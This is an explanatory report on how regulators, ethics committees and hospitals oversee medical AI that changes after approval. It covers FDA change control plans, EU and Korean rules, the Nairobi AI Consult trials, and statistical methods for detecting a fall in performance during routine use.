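- **Trigger:** For three months in a row, the number of sepsis cases is below 80% or above 125% of the number predicted.
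- **Data:** The training records come from at least ten hospitals. The test records come from five others that do not use the alert, and cover 1,000 patients with sepsis and 9,000 without. Two doctors who cannot see the scores decide who had sepsis.
- **Tests:** False alarms must fall by at least a fifth compared with both the original and the current version. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity must lie entirely above 77%, three points below the original's 80%. Sensitivity must be at least 75% at each of the five hospitals.
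- **Release:** The company sends every hospital the results 30 days in advance and can restore the previous version within a day.
- **Impact:** The main risk is missed sepsis, which the sensitivity tests address. Thresholds that hospitals chose for the old version may also no longer fit, so the company recommends a new one to each of them.

The test hospitals do not use the alert because the treatment it prompts would distort their records.

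Suppose the company retrains the original model for the first time. On the test records, the original catches 800 of the 1,000 patients with sepsis and raises 900 false alarms. The new version catches 790 and raises only 540. The share of alerts that are correct rises from 47% to 59%. The confidence interval for its sensitivity is:

0.79 ± 1.96 × √(0.79 × 0.21 / 1,000) = 0.79 ± 0.025

The interval runs from about 76.5% to 81.5%, so the update fails by half a percentage point. The company has to keep using the old version, although many nurses would prefer the new one. It cannot relax the limit on its own, because a change to the plan generally requires a new submission too. But it can submit the new version through the ordinary process and argue that 360 fewer false alarms are worth ten more missed cases.

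The company could also keep retraining until a version passes. A version with a true sensitivity of exactly 77% has about a 2.5% chance of passing the confidence interval test by luck. With ten such versions, each tested on fresh records, the chance that at least one passes is 22%. Reusing test records creates another problem, because the developers gradually learn what is in them. The FDA asks companies how they will prevent this.

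At least one company has used a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a form of lung scarring. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, on patients whose data the developers had not used for training. It also had to perform no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients.

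### How many devices have a plan

Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

Other counts differ. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%, while *Predetermined Change Control Plans* found only 15 AI devices with plans up to the end of that year. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint, lists 22 radiology devices with plans cleared in 2025 alone. With the 28 from 2024, that makes 50, more than the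 43 that Dabek and colleagues found in three years, so the studies cannot all be counting the same thing. One reason may be that the FDA's database and the devices' public summaries sometimes disagree, as the preprint found for 9 of the 34 radiology devices it examined. Even at 16.7%, the highest of these shares, five out of six new devices have no plan.

Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity to improve devices and suspect there are barriers that nobody has yet identified. They may be right, but some companies may not expect to make changes large enough to need a plan. The number of plans is not enough to distinguish these explanations. That would require knowing how many companies held back a useful update because they had no plan.

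Public information about the plans that do exist is often incomplete. Of the 43 devices, 72% had public information on all four elements that Dabek and colleagues looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and a way of notifying users. In the radiology preprint, public summaries scored an average of 5 out of 8, and some scored 0. None of the summaries described continuous monitoring or the amount of drift that would trigger retraining. The full plans may contain both, but a hospital choosing between two products cannot check this.

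### What counts as a substantial modification in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI in many industries, treats AI medical devices as high-risk. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change made after a system goes on sale that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that such a change requires a new conformity assessment, the check a product must pass before sale. Changes that the provider defined in the first assessment and described in the technical documentation do not require a new assessment.

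This resembles the US arrangement, but the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be. The retraining plan for the sepsis alert would probably be enough, but a sentence saying that the company may retrain the model when necessary probably would not. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* criticises this vagueness and notes that the Act gives the European Commission the task of writing guidelines on substantial modification.

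Medical devices also come under the Medical Device Regulation, which has no equivalent concept. Manufacturers manage changes through their quality systems, under the supervision of their notified bodies. EU guidance discusses "significant changes" only to decide whether a device certified under older rules can keep its certificate during the transition to the new ones. The company's planned retraining could therefore be exempt under the AI Act but still need its notified body's agreement under device law.

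The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already need assessment under other EU laws, such as medical devices, it postponed them to 2 August 2028.

Device law may change before then, as the Commission proposed simplifying it on 16 December 2025. Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025) explains that notified bodies would sort changes into three groups: those a manufacturer can make without telling anyone beforehand, those it must report but can make without approval, and those that need approval first. Where appropriate, the notified body and manufacturer could also agree on a predetermined change control plan. RAPS, a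 professional society for regulatory affairs, reports that the Commission wants such plans to make it easier to change software, including AI.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) would also amend Annex I of the AI Act, the list of product laws that determines how the Act applies to devices. The Act's rule on substantial modification might therefore change for medical devices before it starts to apply to them.

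The proposal is not yet law. Mondaq's *How Will The EU Parliament Shape The MDR/IVDR Revision?* describes a draft report of 1 July 2026, in which the member of the European Parliament responsible for it suggested more than 130 amendments. Parliament's health committee has since adopted its position, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee wants to allow certain updates without restarting the full conformity assessment, remove duplicate requirements for AI devices, and have the Commission write tailored rules for them. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to agree on a text, so a company planning updates for 2028 cannot yet know which rules will apply.

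### Korea and the United Kingdom

South Korea has a separate law for digital medical products, the Digital Medical Products Act, which *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI* (2026) describes as a mixture of the American and European approaches. As in the United States, the regulator allows planned changes to an approved product if the company has specified in advance how it will validate them. As in the EU, the law requires extensive documentation that authorities can audit.

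The article, mostly by researchers at Korean institutions, argues that Korea is well placed to supervise changing devices because almost all its hospitals use electronic records and it has national insurance claims databases. These could help the authorities notice when an updated device performs worse. But the article also says that the law is still evolving and faces problems in practice.

Korea's regulator also ties a product's status to what the product does. In 2020, it approved a Samsung blood pressure measurement app as a medical device without treating the whole mobile platform as one. By the same logic, an update that adds a diagnostic or treatment function can turn a wellness app into a medical device. A company that thinks device law doesn't cover its product may not notice this change in status.

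In 2023, the UK, US and Canadian device regulators jointly published five guiding principles for predetermined change control plans. Under these principles, planned changes should be clearly defined, and the company should be able to verify them. An international forum of device regulators has since taken up the idea in its own guideline. Shared principles may let a company reuse most of a plan when it applies for approval in several countries.

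### When a language model's provider changes or retires it

Change control plans are designed for devices that change only when the manufacturer decides. Suppose the company that sells the sepsis alert also sells a diagnostic tool, regulated as a medical device, that reads a patient's notes and lists possible causes of a fever. The tool runs on a general-purpose language model that the company rents from a technology company, under a contract with no promises about medical use.

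The technology company might alter the model without changing its name. The device manufacturer's product may then give different answers from one day to the next, even though the manufacturer has made no update and triggered none of the steps in its plan. The manufacturer may notice only when doctors complain. It could prevent this by contracting for a fixed version or running its own copy of the model. Without either, it cannot keep the product the same as the one the regulator assessed.

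Or the technology company might announce that it will switch the model off in six months and offer a successor. A plan would have to describe the successor in advance, possibly before it exists. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* interprets the FDA's guidance to mean that a plan does not permit "unrestricted model replacement". On that reading, a plan might still permit a restricted replacement, in which the purpose, inputs and output format stay the same and the new model has to pass tests that the FDA has already accepted. It is uncertain whether the FDA would accept this for a model nobody has seen, because it asks for specific changes and a justification for each change to a model's architecture.

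The tests would be harder to design than those for the sepsis alert. The manufacturer could run both models on 2,000 old cases and have doctors rate the lists without knowing which model wrote them. But a new model can make kinds of mistakes that the old one never made and that the rating form does not cover. The test could also miss rare errors. If the doctors find no dangerous error in 2,000 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15% (3 divided by 2,000). At hospitals that use the tool for 10,000 patients a month, there could then be up to 15 dangerous errors every month.

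If a retrained sepsis alert fails its tests, the hospital keeps the old version. That rule also stops working when a supplier retires the language model a tool relies on. If the successor model fails, the manufacturer has to switch the tool off or break the rules. An ordinary new submission may not help if the review takes a year and the old model is withdrawn in six months. For such a tool, the right to keep using the old model until a regulator has decided on the new one may protect patients more than anything in the plan. The manufacturer has to negotiate that right with its supplier, but the FDA's guidance on these plans is addressed only to the manufacturer.

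If the same language model only drafts letters, its replacement often needs no approval anywhere.

### Objections to approving updates in advance

A plan covers only changes that somebody foresaw. *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI* criticizes the US system for providing less structure for unplanned change caused by drift or by the device's surroundings, which it considers the most dangerous kind. The painkiller that hides fever is an example. The company could fix the sepsis alert by telling the model which patients have received the drug, but the alert's plan does not include new inputs, so this change needs a new submission. Meanwhile, the alert catches 55 of every 100 septic patients instead of 80. At the hospital in country B, which sees about 50 sepsis cases a month, a six-month wait would mean 75 additional missed cases.

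The FDA's approach partly meets this objection. A company can name drift as a trigger for retraining in its plan, and can include some new inputs if it lists them in advance. Other changes go through ordinary review, as they did before such plans existed, so a plan does not make unforeseen changes harder to handle. But the 75 missed cases are a drawback of ordinary review, and a regulator that worries only about bad updates will overlook them. The same article raises this concern about the EU, where reassessment could delay updates that a system needs to remain safe.

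Hospitals may also not find out about an update. Dabek and colleagues found a notification plan in the public information on 74% of the devices with change control plans. Of those, 70% relied at least partly on changes to the labelling or instructions, and only 30% used direct correspondence. A nurse who has worked with the alert for two years is unlikely to reread its instructions. The FDA expects companies to explain how they will inform users, and the law allows it to require a notice if a device does not work as intended under its plan. The FDA also asks whether users can decline an update, but does not require companies to let them.

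Another objection is that a plan relies on trusting the company, which tests its own updates and decides whether they have passed, without the FDA seeing the results before release. The FDA responds that the company must produce the same evidence it would otherwise have submitted and keep it on file. If the company later applies for a change outside the plan, it should summarise the updates it has already made, though the FDA does not intend to review again whether they were adequate. How well this works depends on inspections, and outsiders have little information for judging it when the public summaries leave out monitoring.

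Central tests can also hide harm at a single hospital. Suppose the company tests a new version of the alert at ten hospitals with 100 septic patients each. Overall sensitivity rises from 80% to 82%, but it falls to 62% at one hospital. The fictional plan would block this update because it requires a sensitivity of at least 75% at each test hospital. The FDA recommends test data from several sites and separate results for high-risk groups. It also allows different versions for different hospitals if the company explains which local conditions justify them.

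But most hospitals that buy the alert will never be test sites, so they would have to find the problem themselves. With 50 septic patients a month, the hospital in country B could probably detect a fall from 80% to 62% within a few months, if someone checked which patients had sepsis. The hospital would need years to confirm a fall of three points, the most that the company's own plan allows.

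## Why one-time ethics approval fits a changing system badly

An ethics committee gives its main verdict on a study before the first patient joins. The argument that this suits medical AI badly has four premises:

1. Approval covers an intervention as a protocol describes it.
2. The system that patients encounter later will differ from that description.
3. Some risks appear only late in a study, or after it.
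4. Nobody with authority has to look again.

If all four are true, clinicians may end up using a system in a form that no independent body has examined.

### How far each premise holds

Committees approve what a protocol describes, but researchers choose how specific the description is. If the protocol for a trial of the fictional sepsis alert named version 3.2 with a threshold of 30%, every update would need an amendment. The protocol could instead describe an alert that the company may retrain once a year if the new version passes certain tests. A committee can reject a description that is too vague for its members to know what they would be approving.

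Whether a system will change after approval depends mostly on the product and the length of the study. The supplier of a language model may replace it within months. A locked model keeps its parameters, and in Hong Kong a model trained on ten-year-old records still ranked patients well. But the patients and staff around a locked model change. The later system may be better than the one the committee reviewed, but the committee cannot tell that from evidence about the old version.

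In WHO's view, ethics committees examine research too early, partly because some risks appear late. Researchers may think of a new use for a data set only when a project is well under way, and bias may not surface until the later stages. Wider social effects follow once people use the product outside the study. There may be little time to react, because a commercial product can follow the release of AI research in as little as 12 months, while a drug can take a decade or longer. But a committee can foresee many risks at the start, such as those of a training set that includes very few children.

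US rules also discourage review boards from looking far ahead. Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady point out in *Institutional Review Board Approval* that, under federal rules, boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Boards may interpret this rule in different ways. A board reviewing a sepsis alert might foresee alert fatigue in the hospitals that later buy it, but conclude that it could not take that risk into account.

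International guidelines require ethics committees to keep reviewing a study while it is running, but according to WHO, committees often neglect this review or never carry it out because they lack the resources. Revised US rules that took effect in 2019 no longer require it for most minimal-risk studies. The committee's duty ends when the study does. A device regulator may then have a duty to review the system, but only if it counts as a medical device.

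The argument for another review applies only when all its premises hold. One careful review may be enough for a three-month trial of a locked model that estimates a child's bone age from a hand X-ray, because the model and the X-ray machine stay the same and a radiologist checks every estimate. The argument is strongest for a tool that runs on a rented language model, stays in use after its trial and falls outside device law.

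### The AI Consult studies in Nairobi

AI Consult, a tool used by the Kenyan clinic network Penda Health, fits that description. It also complicates the argument, because an ethics committee reviewed two studies of it and some of the changes made after approval probably improved it.

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. AI Consult sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, and shows a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The officer must acknowledge a red alert but can ignore the advice. In the first version, from February 2024, officers had to request feedback and did so in only about 60% of visits. The second version, from January 2025, checks every visit automatically.

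*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of the second version at 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to it. The total in the abstract is 39,849 visits, although the two groups add up to 39,579. Doctors who did not know which group a visit belonged to rated a sample of 5,666. In the main period, from 1 March to 18 April 2025, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Their patients did not clearly do better. In a follow-up call, 3.8% of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could easily be chance. About 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

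The error figures warrant caution because OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, and because two doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, warns that unusually high baseline error rates may have inflated the reductions in errors. The published figures imply that the raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool.

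The tool changed during the study. In February, which Penda treated as an induction period, staff rewrote the prompts and adjusted the alert thresholds so that the tool stopped recommending tests the clinics could not do. They also rewrote code because responses had become too slow. In March, managers began to coach clinicians and show them how often they left red alerts unresolved. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the induction period, too small to distinguish from zero, and 13% afterwards. The software and the coaching changed at nearly the same time, so the study cannot separate their effects. Still, a committee that insisted on the January version would have kept clinicians using a slower tool with less suitable advice.

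An infant with a fever and low oxygen levels also died during the induction period. The tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen, but it did not yet display such alerts reliably, and the researchers could not establish whether the clinician saw them. A young adult with chest pain died in the comparison group, where the tool ran silently. It had raised several red alerts, which the study's design hid from the clinician. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm. But a committee reviewing a silent phase should ask beforehand whether anyone has to act on a warning that the treating clinician cannot see.

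Penda's own staff reviewed 100 cases from the first version of the tool and judged no response unsafe, which gave managers the confidence to go further. Later evidence was less favourable. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), a review of the tool's earlier use, identified actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of consultations, and more than half of those recommendations appeared in the clinician's final notes. In 8.0% of consultations, the tool's advice led clinicians to remove a risk that had been in their original notes. The two reviews may have used different standards for harm, so they do not show that the tool became more dangerous. The later review was published in March 2026, long after both Nairobi studies had finished enrolling patients.

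*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the second study, a randomised trial that started four days after the first ended. Treatment failure, which included unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and missed diagnoses, occurred within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (Michigan Public, 2026), a story by the US public broadcaster NPR, calls this a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is misleading because the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. An expert panel rated clinicians' notes as better when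 they had the tool. It also judged 42 of 1,000 red-alert responses at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 30 January to 18 April 2025 | 22 April to 16 July 2025 |
| Size | 39,579 visits, 106 clinicians, 15 clinics | 9,691 patients, 103 clinicians, 16 clinics |
| Label | Quality improvement study | Cluster-randomised trial |
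| Ethics approval | Amref Health Africa's committee | Amref Health Africa's committee |
| Other permissions | Health ministry, digital health agency, Nairobi County, national science commission | Nairobi and Kiambu counties, national science commission |
| Patients' consent | Penda's general form | Written consent to the trial |

The Kenyan device regulator decided that the tool was outside its remit. The committee reviewed the tool a second time because researchers proposed a second study, but ordinary use after the trial does not prompt another review. According to the NPR story, one of the researchers is working to bring the tool to health systems around the world. Penda designed it so that another language model can easily replace GPT-4o. One reason to replace it is that, according to OpenAI, its models' scores on HealthBench, the company's own test of answers to health questions, doubled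 between GPT-4o and the later model o3. Other countries may therefore receive a version that neither study tested.

### When retraining is research and when it is quality improvement

Penda called its first study quality improvement, but it assigned clinicians at random and published the results for other health systems to use. CIOMS defines work designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge as research, and the Kenyan authorities required a research licence. The label still affected the consent requirements. The committee reasoned that patients were getting the care they would have received in the phased rollout and that the study only added an analysis of routine records, so it accepted Penda's general consent form. In the trial, research assistants asked each patient for written consent before the consultation. The trial involved extra follow-up calls, but patients' exposure to the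 tool was almost the same in both studies.

Retraining a model on patients' data raises the same problem. A hospital that refits the sepsis alert to its own records for use on its own wards is doing quality improvement, not research, unless it also sets up a comparison that it plans to publish.

It is hard to decide whether a company is doing research when it pools records from ten hospitals and sells the retrained model to a hundred others. The company wants to improve its product rather than publish a study. But the product is worth buying only if what the model learned from the first ten hospitals also holds in the others, and knowledge that does so would be generalizable. In the United States, the company could often avoid the question by first removing patients' identities from the records.

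Leaving the decision to the people who want the data is risky. WHO describes a collaboration in which the UK's National Health Service gave identifiable patient records to DeepMind, an AI company. Both parties claimed that patients had given implied consent, and no ethics committee approved the project. WHO says this may show that both were willing to avoid review while the rules were unclear.

Two questions would settle most cases better than the label does: whether anyone intends to use the result outside the place that supplied the data, and whether anyone will change a patient's care in order to find something out. If the answer to either is yes, a committee should at least decide whether the work needs review. Otherwise, the hospital's own quality checks should be enough. But companies retrain models on pooled data all the time, so committees would need a quick way to handle routine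 cases.

### Objections to the argument

Ethics oversight already has ways to deal with change. Researchers submit amendments, committees conduct continuing review, and many trials have a data and safety monitoring board, a group of outside experts who examine results while the trial runs. The Nairobi trial's board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend changing, suspending or stopping the trial. Researchers had to report deaths and other serious events to the board and the ethics committees within 48 hours.

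During a trial, continuing review, amendments and safety boards are a good answer to the concern that ethics approval happens only once. If continuing review fails because committees lack money and staff, the obvious remedy is to provide them rather than create another form of oversight. But researchers can only submit an amendment for a change they know about, and the supplier of a language model may not tell them about one. A safety board looks for harm to participants and may not notice that a new version of the model works slightly worse. None of these arrangements continues after the study.

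Change alone is not a sufficient reason for another ethics review. Surgeons refine operations for years, mostly without asking a committee, and manufacturers submit a steady stream of device changes to the FDA. But a surgeon who alters a technique affects only their own patients and usually sees how they recover. Penda's AI Consult was calling its language model more than 8,000 times a day, so a badly worded prompt could affect patients in every clinic at once. Unlike conventional medical devices, AI Consult also had no regulator.

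Adaptive drug trials are a stronger counterexample. Researchers may drop a dose that does not work or assign more patients to the better treatment, under rules that a committee approved before the trial began. A committee can therefore approve a process of change as well as a fixed treatment, and could do the same for an AI tool. However, a drug usually stays chemically the same throughout such a trial, while an update to an AI tool changes the treatment itself. Rules also cover only what somebody foresaw. Penda could not have listed in January all the complaints clinicians would make in February, but it could have set limits on its response, such as requiring missing vital signs to always trigger a red alert.

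Finally, a company can lock a model and test it like a drug. If the locked version stays in use for years, this removes most of the worry about updates, but not about drift. The trial can take a long time, though. One of the researchers told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference in treatment failures. The Nairobi trial enrolled 9,691 people in 12 weeks, and at that pace enrolling 139,000 would take more than three years. Clinicians would have to keep using an old language model throughout, or the trial would end up testing several. Locking works better when the outcome is common or quick to measure, because the trial can then finish before the version is out of date.

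### What a trial must record about versions

Two reporting guidelines from 2020 cover which version of an algorithm a trial uses. Under SPIRIT-AI, researchers should state in the trial protocol which version they will use, and under CONSORT-AI, they should state in the report of the finished trial which version they used. According to the explanation of the CONSORT-AI item, they should also report whether that version is the same as in earlier studies, whether it changed during the trial and, if so, what changed and why.

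Without this information, a trial can produce a result that doesn't describe any version of the tool. Suppose treatment fails in 3% of 1,000 patients treated with one version and in 1% of another 1,000 treated with its replacement. A report that combines them gives a failure rate of 2%. Hospitals relying on that figure would underestimate the benefit of the replacement and be too confident in the old version.

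For a tool built on a language model, researchers need to record the model's name, the standing instructions, the alert thresholds, the settings that control how much answers vary, and the dates of any changes. Agweyu and colleagues, who followed CONSORT-AI, reported much of this, including the tool's version, the model and its settings, and the full prompt. They also reported that a configuration error gave some clinicians in the control group access to the tool, causing 45 protocol violations.

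The paper specifies a May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but the first patient joined the trial on 22 April, and the protocol page, PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), dates from March. The release date may be a mistake for May 2024, when OpenAI first released GPT-4o. If it is correct, the trial must have used a different release for its first patients. An exact model identifier and its dates of use would have resolved this. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a "temporal benchmark" and expect newer versions to perform better.

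A continuously learning model has no stable version, so researchers would have to save copies at fixed intervals and record which copy produced each patient's result. Readers could then check whether the model improved during the trial or only looked good on average.

### What participants can consent to

Patients in the Nairobi trial were told that an electronic tool incorporating AI would assist clinicians, but not whether their own clinician had it. That description would still have been true if Penda had replaced the language model halfway through the trial. This seems acceptable for a single consultation, because the patient encounters one version, the clinician makes the decisions, and few patients would decide differently about taking part if they knew which version it was.

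People who use an AI tool at home for two years cannot give informed consent at the start to updates that its developers have not yet thought of. They can consent to a range of changes if the researchers explain it in plain terms. For example, the researchers could say that the software may become more accurate but will not collect new kinds of data or change a dose without a doctor. The researchers would only need to tell participants about updates within that range. They should ask for consent again before a change that increases the risk, collects more data, sends data to another company or removes a clinician from the decision.

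Advance consent to changes in a system can be too broad to mean much. A form that allows "any improvement" lets the developer decide what to change, but asking participants to approve every small correction would teach them to sign without reading. The ethics committee therefore has to judge whether the limits on changes are specific enough for a participant to recognise when the researchers have crossed them.

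Consent to the use of data is separate from consent to the tool. In the first Nairobi study, the researchers excluded patients who had not agreed to Penda's general consent form from the analysis. But the tool reviewed every visit, so clinicians could still use it when treating those patients. Patients who had agreed could withdraw their data until 15 days after the study period. After that, the researchers could no longer remove an individual's records because they had anonymised them.

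Retraining makes withdrawal even harder. A hospital can delete a patient's record, but the record has already influenced the parameters of any model trained on it, and reliably removing that influence may require retraining the model without the record. WHO notes that the World Medical Association's Declaration of Taipei, which covers health databases, requires researchers to warn people that they may be unable to withdraw data once it is no longer identifiable. A consent form for a trial of a changing system should also state whether the developer will train later versions on participants' records, and by what date participants must withdraw to keep their records out of the next version.

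## Monitoring after deployment

When the trial of the fictional sepsis alert ends, the ethics committees stop following it, but the alert still scores 500 patients a month. Detecting a decline then depends on post-deployment monitoring, the systematic measurement of a system's performance and effects in routine use. A hospital has to track several measurements, because a fault that is obvious in one can be invisible in another.

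| What to watch | For the sepsis alert | A fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Missing values and the range of each measurement | The laboratory starts to report in different units |
| Outputs | Alerts per 100 patients | The number of alerts doubles overnight |
| Accuracy | Sensitivity and the share of alerts that are correct | A painkiller hides fever |
| Calibration | Observed cases divided by predicted cases | Sepsis becomes rarer, but the scores stay high |
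| Subgroups | The same figures for cancer patients or the over-80s | The average holds up while one group does worse |
| Clinicians' responses | Alerts opened, and time from alert to antibiotics | Nurses stop responding |
| Patient outcomes | Deaths from sepsis and days in intensive care | An accurate alert helps nobody |
| Software version | Version, threshold and date of every change | A fault began with an update |

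The version log takes almost no effort to keep, and the other figures are hard to interpret without it. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) cites an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had undergone software updates. A hospital that does not know when its software changed cannot tell drift from a faulty update, and the two need different fixes.

Patient outcomes matter most but give the weakest signal that a model's performance has declined. If the alert's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%, it misses ten more septic patients per 1,000 admissions. If each miss raises the patient's risk of death by ten percentage points, that adds one death per 1,000 admissions, which is hard to detect in a hospital where 20 in 1,000 may die anyway and the number varies by four or five through chance alone. Many hospitals also have no trial result to compare their outcomes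 with. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), the overwhelming majority of AI devices cleared by the FDA have no linked prospective study of outcomes that matter to patients.

### Checks that do not need a diagnosis

The quickest checks compare this month's inputs with those of a reference period, such as the first three months of use. Guan and colleagues describe the general method, which is to choose a measure of the difference between two distributions and raise a flag when it exceeds a fixed limit. A common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For temperature, this is the largest gap between the two periods in the share of patients below any given cut-off. With n patients in each period, a gap above about 1.36 × √(2/n) is statistically significant at the 5% level.

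The limit for raising a flag is about 9 percentage points with 500 patients per period but less than 1 with 50,000, so a large hospital group will get flags for differences that no clinician would care about. Testing many inputs produces more false flags. If a hospital tests 34 unrelated inputs at the 5% level, there is an 83% chance that at least one will be flagged even if nothing has changed. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, but the tests then miss more real changes.

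Input checks can run every night because they don't depend on knowing who had sepsis. For the same reason, they cannot distinguish a harmful change from a harmless one. The painkiller that hides fever would show up as lower temperatures, but so would the end of the flu season. If a new infection raises the risk for patients with a given set of measurements, the inputs may look the same as before. A single absurd value also goes undetected in monthly comparisons. Guan and colleagues treat such values separately because one bad input can cause a confident but wrong prediction. The software has to catch them before it scores the patient.

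Counting alerts is even simpler, but the count can mislead. At launch, the alert goes off for 85 of the hospital's 500 monthly patients, and chance typically moves that number by about 8. When sepsis falls to 2% of admissions, the number drops to 57, which is easy to notice. When the painkiller hides fever, the alert misses 45 of every 100 septic patients, but the number drops only to about 73, which could be mistaken for chance variation.

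### How long a fault stays hidden

To measure sensitivity, the hospital must find out which patients had sepsis and whether the alert went off for each. It needs enough sepsis cases for a statistical test to detect a fall in sensitivity from p₀ to p₁ 80% of the time, while wrongly indicating a fall only 5% of the time if sensitivity is still p₀.

With n cases, chance moves the observed sensitivity around its true value with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The first requirement puts the alarm limit 1.645 standard deviations below p₀, and the second puts it 0.842 standard deviations above p₁. Both must describe the same limit:

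p₀ − 1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n) = p₁ + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n)

Solving for n gives:

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

For a fall from 80% to 70%, this is [(1.645 × 0.4 + 0.842 × 0.458) / 0.1]², or about 109 sepsis cases. How long the hospital takes to collect them depends on how common sepsis is:

| Fall in sensitivity | Sepsis cases needed | Patients needed | Time at 500 patients a month |
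|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 70%, 10% have sepsis | 109 | 1,090 | 2 months |
| 80% to 70%, 2% have sepsis | 109 | 5,450 | 11 months |
| 80% to 70% in a subgroup of one patient in ten, 10% have sepsis | 109 | 10,900 | 22 months |
| 80% to 55% (the painkiller), 10% have sepsis | 19 | 190 | Under 2 weeks |
| 80% to 77%, 10% have sepsis | 1,139 | 11,390 | 23 months |

In each of the first three rows, the alert misses about 11 more patients than it should before the hospital has enough cases. For the subgroup, those extra misses are spread over nearly two years, so doctors are unlikely to notice a pattern.

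These times are best-case because they assume that the hospital identifies every case of sepsis, knows the original sensitivity exactly and runs the test once, when it has enough cases. Even then, the test has a 20% chance of missing the fall.

### Control charts

A hospital wants to check sensitivity every month. If it ran a test at the 5% significance level each time, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A control chart is designed for repeated checks. The simplest version plots each month's sensitivity against a line at 80% and a limit three standard deviations below it. With 50 sepsis cases a month, the limit is 63%. False alarms then occur in about one month in 400, but if sensitivity fell to 70%, the monthly result would cross the limit only 14% of the time, and the hospital would wait seven months for a signal on average.

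A cumulative sum chart detects a decline faster than separate monthly checks because it adds up small losses over time. For example, each missed case might add 3 points to a running total and each correct alert subtract 1, with a minimum of zero. At 80% sensitivity, the total tends to fall, since in every 100 cases 20 misses add 60 points and 80 correct alerts subtract 80. At 70%, it tends to rise, since 30 misses add 90 points and 70 correct alerts subtract 70. If the hospital investigates whenever the total reaches 30, it will detect this drop in sensitivity after about 118 cases on average, or a little over two months. A false alarm will occur roughly once every four and a half years.

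Neither chart explains what has changed. Both can also miss a slow decline if somebody keeps resetting the target to the most recent results.

### Finding the cases that the alert missed

The charts depend on reliable diagnoses, and the main difficulty is finding septic patients who triggered no alert. A hospital that reviews only alerts can calculate how many were correct, but not the system's sensitivity.

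Reviewing every patient takes a lot of doctors' time, so hospitals can have them label a periodic sample instead. Of 1,000 patients at launch, 170 trigger an alert and 830 do not. The doctors might review all 170 and one in five of the rest, for a total of 336 records. Among the 166 sampled patients without an alert, they should find about 4 of the 20 missed cases, which they multiply by five to estimate the total. If they happen to find only 2, the estimated sensitivity rises to 89%, and if they find 6, it falls to 73%, although the true figure is 80%. Reviewing fewer records therefore makes the estimate much less precise. The doctors can recover some precision by sampling more heavily from patients who received antibiotics or scored just below the threshold, provided that they correct for this in the calculation.

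Some outcomes also take time to confirm. If doctors need a month to settle each sepsis diagnosis, the two months become three. A cancer that software misses on a mammogram may not be found for a year or more, and by then the company may have replaced the version that missed it. Input and output checks are most useful during these delays.

Outcomes that treatment has altered are harder to deal with than outcomes that arrive late. In the earlier example, successful treatment made a sensitivity of 80% look like 67%. If a hospital's nurses learn to respond faster, the alert could therefore appear to get worse, and the hospital could try to fix an alert that still works.

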